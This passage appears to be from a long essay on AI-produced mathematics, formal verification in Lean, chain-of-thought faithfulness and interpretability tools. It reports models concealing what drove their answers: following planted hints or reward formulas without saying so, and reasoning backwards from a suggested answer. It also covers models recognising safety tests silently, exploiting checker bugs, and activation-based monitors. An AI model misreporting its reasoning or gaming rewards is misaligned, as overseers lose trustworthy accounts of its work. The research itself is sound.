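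Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had described how to test this kind of claim, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. He wanted to know whether the formal statement says what people think it says, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported a day after the release that the proof had passed on all four counts:

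- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps.
- Volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that this was exactly what Alpöge's code proved.
- Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. They ran on a copy that could not execute any of the original code, in case it contained something malicious.

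The last of these checks matters because an AI system might look for a flaw in the checker instead of a proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that must approve every proof. He had not seen a model exploit one without being asked. Using several checkers protects against a programming mistake in one of them, but a flaw in Lean's logic could make them all wrong. Breitner therefore wrote a checker with a proof of its reliability, which assumes only that standard set theory is sound. This checker and another of the same kind accepted the Riemann proof.

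The hypothesis is therefore proved, and nobody needed to know anything about Claude's internal states to prove it. The proof would be just as good if a machine typing at random had produced the same 17 million lines. Anscombe's point about the printing press applies almost word for word.

### Where meaning still matters in a formal proof

People did use understanding in the process, to decide what the statement meant. Buzzard gives an example of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. But the code refers to Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, though it compiles. Only someone who knows what Fermat meant can spot this kind of mistake, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as written. It would reject any purported proof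 of this false statement, but if the mistake had made the statement trivially true, Lean would have accepted the proof.

It is sometimes hard to spot when formal code doesn't state the theorem it is meant to prove. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of code, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

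A formal proof may also fail to match the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. They found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying text. The Lean proof may still be valid, but its validity would not show that the written argument is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no accompanying written argument.

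Where there is no formal proof, people have to rely on how often a system has been right before. Of the around 400 OpenAI papers without Lean code, three have been withdrawn because of a sign error. That is below 1 per cent, but it includes only errors that people have found so far. Estimating reliability would require checking a random sample.

### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians usually want more than a guarantee that a result is true. Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and put Alpöge's last.

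De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, explain this with two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that AI has produced answers to such problems but not solutions, since a solution requires both kinds of proof. The distinction matches the difference between the first credential and the last, even if one disputes their use of "solution".

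People can also grasp an idea and still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that within hours readers had used AI models to find problems in it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, so Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. A Lean (2026) presentation describes them as verifying and simplifying it "without fully understanding the proof". Their check removed Scholze's doubts, even though he understood the reasoning better than they did.

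The mathematician Benjamin Friedman is less comfortable with this division of labour. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that doing so is basically an appeal to authority. He describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who yields only when forced to, and he regards Lean as a mechanical sceptic. He thinks mathematicians do not know that a theorem is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves.

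By this standard we know very little, since few people have checked for themselves even that uranium is radioactive. Relying on the proof checker Lean also differs from taking an expert's word, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But Friedman is right that a certificate doesn't provide the reasons. Unlike understanding the proof, having a certificate doesn't help someone see which of the proof's ideas might work on other problems.

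### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Most language model output is not in Lean. Models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and readers naturally assume this is how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its conclusion. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was unfaithful because it described carrying the one, which the model had not done.

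In that case the model's explanation came after its answer, but reasoning written before an answer can also be unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to work out five times the cosine of 23,423 and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and gave 4 as the answer. The researchers traced its activations and found that it had started from the 4 in the question and worked backwards to a cosine that would produce it. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the correct answer was 3. On an easy problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model's internal steps matched the ones it wrote down.

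Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to A when it saw the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model mentioned this influence in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

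In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, as if the answer had been fixed before the argument. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13 per cent of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, on only 0.04 per cent.

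Despite these results, written reasoning may still help produce a model's answer. A hint that gives away the answer takes no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything down. In a 2025 study, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made hints harder to use, so that a model had to do several steps of work to benefit from them. The models then generally did that work in their written reasoning, where a reader could see it. Written reasoning also becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards.

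Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a model's reasoning often affects its conclusion. In Smolin and Wilder's study, a model's probabilities varied with the line of reasoning it had followed. Arghal and colleagues could decode an agent's next move much better after it had written its reasoning than before, so in many cases the agent had apparently not yet decided when it began reasoning. Neither experiment establishes that the particular reasons given led to the answer. To test this, researchers would have to change a single step and see whether the answer changed as the argument implies it should.

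An unfaithful argument, one that misstates how the model reached its conclusion, can still be valid, and a reader who checks it can rely on it as much as on an argument in a book. A model that regularly misstates its reasons may still judge reliably, like the many experienced doctors who cannot explain how they recognised an illness. Unfaithfulness does the most harm when the reader cannot check the argument and treats it as evidence of how the model judged the case. If a model recommends an operation because of a remark in the prompt but cites the patient's scan, a doctor who agrees about the scan will trust the recommendation for the wrong reason.

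It also undermines any claim that the model grasped the reasons it gave, since they were not, in Anscombe's phrase, genuinely its reasons. But even a faithful account would not be enough to show that the model grasped its reasons. An adder that printed each carry would faithfully report how it reached 12 without understanding why carrying works.

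## What opening the machine can and cannot show

A model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so researchers also look inside it. People at the Manchester seminar of October 1949 discussed how to investigate a machine that nobody understands. They knew only machines that engineers had designed, so applying their remarks to trained networks is a modern comparison.

### Prodding an unknown machine

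The physiologist J. Z. Young told the seminar that nobody knew what to measure in a brain. Physiologists study a system they did not make, but they can stimulate points in it and see what happens. Young asked whether machine builders did the same. Max Newman suggested approaching a calculating machine from the outside, asking how it was designed, and then trying the same methods on the brain. A speaker not named in the minutes replied that one could apply impulses to the machine too.

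Interventions on neural networks are close to what this speaker proposed. Young also mentioned octopuses that had lost a centre of cells and could remember a simple trick for only five or six minutes, instead of eight to ten days. Researchers do something similar when they switch off part of a network. Networks are easier to study than Young's octopuses because researchers can record every unit, undo the damage and run the same input again.

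Blum suggests that the exchange contrasts a brain, which can still surprise the person prodding it, with a machine whose blueprint makes everything predictable. A trained network is a machine with no such blueprint. It better fits another of Turing's remarks at the seminar, that one may "play about" with a machine and get the desired result without knowing the reason.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) remarked that nobody could find the programme inserted into quite a simple machine. As an example, he described a small programme he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. Trying every sixteen-figure number at two seconds each would take about 600 million years.

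This is a good argument against relying on a model's answers alone, since nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts. It applies less directly to researchers who have a network's weights. They already have the programme, if that means a complete list of the operations the machine carries out, but they lack the explanation a programmer could have given of what each part is for.

The same distinction complicates Polanyi's claim that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. Anyone with a network's weights and a description of its architecture can make an exact copy, so in one sense the network is fully specified. But nobody can yet specify what, if anything, most of its states stand for. Turing replied that nobody has specified the mind yet, and his reply seems fair about networks too.

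### The black box

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, described an engineer given a sealed box with terminals for input and output. The engineer may apply whatever voltages or shocks he likes and record what comes out, and from this he must deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby thought people were often in this position. A child, for example, learns to open a door by its handle without seeing the mechanism that connects the handle to the latch.

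*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies cybernetics to language-model agents, states that a rich enough record of a system's inputs and outputs can substitute for knowledge of its structure, provided the tests bring out the differences in its responses. This is close to what the cyberneticists of 1943 called behaviouristic study.

A record of a machine's inputs and outputs can leave its mechanism undecided. Suppose a sealed box has a button and a lamp that lights on every third press. The box might contain a wheel with three positions, one of which closes the lamp's circuit, or a wheel with six positions, two opposite ones of which close it. No sequence of presses, however long, could reveal which wheel is inside.

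Someone who opens the box can tell the three-position wheel from the six-position wheel by counting the positions, or by removing one contact that closes the circuit. After that removal, the lamp never lights again if the wheel has three positions, but lights on every sixth press if it has six. The two mechanisms behave alike until someone intervenes inside, which is why intervening on a network can reveal more than its ordinary answers do. A model that adds by estimating the sum and looking up its last digit may give the same answers to thousands of sums as a pupil who carries the one, but damaging the estimate would cause errors that the pupil's method would not produce.

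The problem can return when researchers look inside a model, because they often study a more readable substitute network, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that matching outputs cannot show that the substitute works the same way as the original. In their view, testing the substitute's features on the original model helped, because a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that did not appear there, but it did not remove the problem.

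### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple machines and asked how their behaviour would look to someone who could not see the wiring. One has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each wheel driven by its own motor. A wire runs from the left sensor to the left motor and another from the right sensor to the right motor. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor turns.

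Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the right, so that the right sensor reads 5 and the left sensor reads 3. The right wheel turns faster than the left, so the vehicle swerves left, away from the lamp. As it moves into darker places, both readings fall and it slows down. Braitenberg called this vehicle a coward.

In Braitenberg's next vehicle the wires cross, so the right sensor drives the left motor and the left sensor drives the right. With the same lamp, the left wheel now turns faster and the vehicle swerves towards the light. Both sensor readings rise as it approaches, so it speeds up and may crash into the lamp. Braitenberg called this vehicle aggressive.

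Another vehicle has uncrossed wires again, but light slows the motors. If each wheel turns at 8 minus the reading of the sensor on its side, the wheel speeds are briefly the same as in the aggressive vehicle:

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Left wheel when both readings rise by 2 | Right wheel when both readings rise by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same side, light speeds the motor | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
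| Crossed, light speeds the motor | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Same side, light slows the motor | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

At first an observer could not tell the last two vehicles apart by their movements. Closer to the lamp, one charges at it, while the other slows and stops facing it. Braitenberg described the second behaviour as love.

Braitenberg drew a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" from simple machines whose sensors are wired to motors. It is easy to invent such a machine and watch what it does, but much harder to work out what is inside from its behaviour. With two sensors and two motors there are four possible wires. Each can speed up its motor, slow it down or be absent, which allows 81 wirings. An analyst has to rule out 80 of these to find the one the inventor chose. With ten sensors and ten motors, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ wirings. Braitenberg added that people who analyse a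 machine tend to overestimate how complicated it is. For example, an observer might suspect a fear of light in a machine that has only two wires.

Training a network is also downhill in Braitenberg's sense, but there is no inventor to consult afterwards about how the result works. He was writing about analysis from the outside, and having the full wiring helps. But with billions of weights, the analyst still has to find out which combinations matter and what to call them.

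### Structure in the network and concepts in the observer

The case that researchers recover real structure from networks has grown stronger. For years, many thought single neurons were the wrong thing to study, because one neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent several unrelated concepts.

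In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people misread much of the evidence. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1. In a version with a different architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If people could read a meaning into any pattern, they should have been able to interpret the original layer too, though better tools account for some of the difference between the two results.

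Language models have followed a similar course. A 2023 study of a small model scored its neurons' interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median was 0. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, have one main job. (The count treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.) This figure depends on what counts as one job, for example, on whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two.

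*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of neurons in several ways, including how well they predict when a neuron will fire. It also compares neurons with random directions in the network. The comparison matters because a person, or a language model writing the descriptions, can usually find some theme in a set of examples.

Some of the same work has also been used to argue that researchers project their own concepts onto networks. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to retrieve, and the example helped convince many others of superposition. The connections were real, but Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network reads that combination, so they did not serve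 the purpose the researchers had proposed.

A tool can mislead in the opposite way, by making a coherent neuron look incoherent. One neuron responded to text about the *Titanic* and to seemingly unrelated text. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", but the researchers' tool had analysed only the preceding words. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" during training, and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it a home-improvement neuron and be puzzled when it responded to other words containing "iy".

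A useful test of a neuron's label is whether it predicts when the neuron fires, but Šekrst and Geld note that a label can pass this test by naming something that merely correlates with the real cause. They cite an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. The label "horse detector" would have predicted the classifier's output very well on those pictures, but it would have failed once someone removed the tag or put it on a picture of a car.

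The two cases are compatible. Networks contain regularities that exist whether or not researchers look for them, but the names researchers give them are often guesses. Psychological names such as "goal" and "belief" deserve the most suspicion because they imply much more than a reliable response. If cutting one of the crossed wires stops Braitenberg's vehicle from driving at lamps, this is evidence that the vehicle needs the wire for that behaviour, but not that the wire contains aggression.

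### Turning activations into text

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a change of direction at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand how networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

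One reason, according to Lindsey, is that newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Work on tools that translate internal activity into text has made better progress than the attempt at a complete account. Anthropic has begun to base monitors on these tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

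*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, built from two adapted copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation (here, the full list of numbers at one layer and one point in the text) and writes a short description of it. The second copy receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original numbers. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the numbers accurately.

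This method avoids an obvious difficulty. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark the descriptions right or wrong directly. The researchers measure success by

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the rebuilt activations lie at an average squared distance of 3 from the originals, the share of variance recovered is 0.7. The tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

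This measure does not require the text to make sense. In some early trials, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training the first copy to write summaries of the preceding text, and later penalised it for drifting too far from that style. To check whether the descriptions carried a private code between the two copies, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

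They could also compare the descriptions with the text given to the model, and the descriptions often included false claims about it. When the text was about Korean historical records, for instance, a description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims did not fall as training went on.

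The descriptions are more convincing when independent evidence supports them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language.

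Another case shows how much judgement it can take to interpret these descriptions. A rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered a mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. A second method supported their account of where the 491 came from, but provided less evidence about whether "deception" was the right word.

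### What the checks test

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a description can identify an internal state without explaining it. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about those words may be all the second copy needs to rebuild the activation, in which case deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. A false claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only if it made the rebuilt activation less accurate.

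Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested something close to this by deleting single claims about the text. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is encouraging, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to suggest that the score measures closeness rather than truth. The experiment also covered only claims about the text, whereas the disputed claims are about what the model is doing.

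Other researchers have tried to make the check more independent. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the copy that trained alongside the describer with scores from a separate copy that has had no chance to adapt to it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) turn an activation into text and test whether a separate model can answer questions from that text. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. Both papers test what information a description preserves. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* expressly does not use "faithfulness" to mean that a description captures the model's later computation.

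Researchers have to intervene on a model to test a claim about its computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the description of Claude's planned rhyme. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time, but the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

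A second experiment avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and applied the difference at a single point in the instructions. Odd numbers became much more common, even though the edit did not name any number. They took this as evidence that the description captured the model's "latent belief about the situation".

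Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but not that this makes it a belief. It could be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and either would respond to the edit in the same way. Further experiments could separate these possibilities. If the state is a belief about which numbers earn points, the edit should also change the rule the model gives when asked, and should push the model towards even numbers when its task is to lose points. Neither effect would be expected if the state were only a disposition to write odd or even numbers. To distinguish a belief from a record of the instructions, one could tell the model that the formula is out of date. A belief about the reward should then change, while a record of what the formula says could stay the same.

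The difficulty is greatest in judging whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which matters a good deal in safety testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for references to testing in descriptions from 16 evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5 per cent of conversations had such references, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned testing in its written output. Such references also appeared in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, but the two sessions involved were conversations about designing tests. Making the prompts more realistic reduced the references or left them unchanged.

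These results show that some state tracks a difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that registered artificial prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would behave the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's belief directly. In another of their experiments, investigators used the tool to uncover a hidden motive in a model. They knew the correct answer in that case only because researchers had trained the motive into the model, and nobody has such an answer for a model in ordinary use.

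### After a complete account

If researchers could trace every cause and effect inside a large model, they would settle many disputes about what its states do, but perhaps not about what those states mean. We can already explain completely how Braitenberg's vehicles work. Yet two people can examine the wiring of the vehicle he calls a coward, agree about every movement it will make, and still disagree about whether it dislikes light.

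Polanyi gave a reason to expect this in material for a 1961 class, which Blum quotes. He said machines "embody rules that are not laws of nature" and gave bursting boilers as an example of failure. A complete physical account would describe the burst as accurately as normal running, but no one could tell from it that the burst was a failure without also knowing what the boiler was for.

Error in a network raises the same problem. On theories that base content on function, the missing information may lie in the network's training, which a map of the finished mechanism would leave out. Someone like Searle or Jonas could accept every measurement and would still deny that the network's states meant anything to the machine.

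A complete account would nevertheless rule out many descriptions. For example, the aggressive vehicle cannot hold a grudge against a lamp, even if an observer who saw it hit the same one every evening might describe it that way. A grudge requires some trace of the past, and the vehicle's two wires store nothing.
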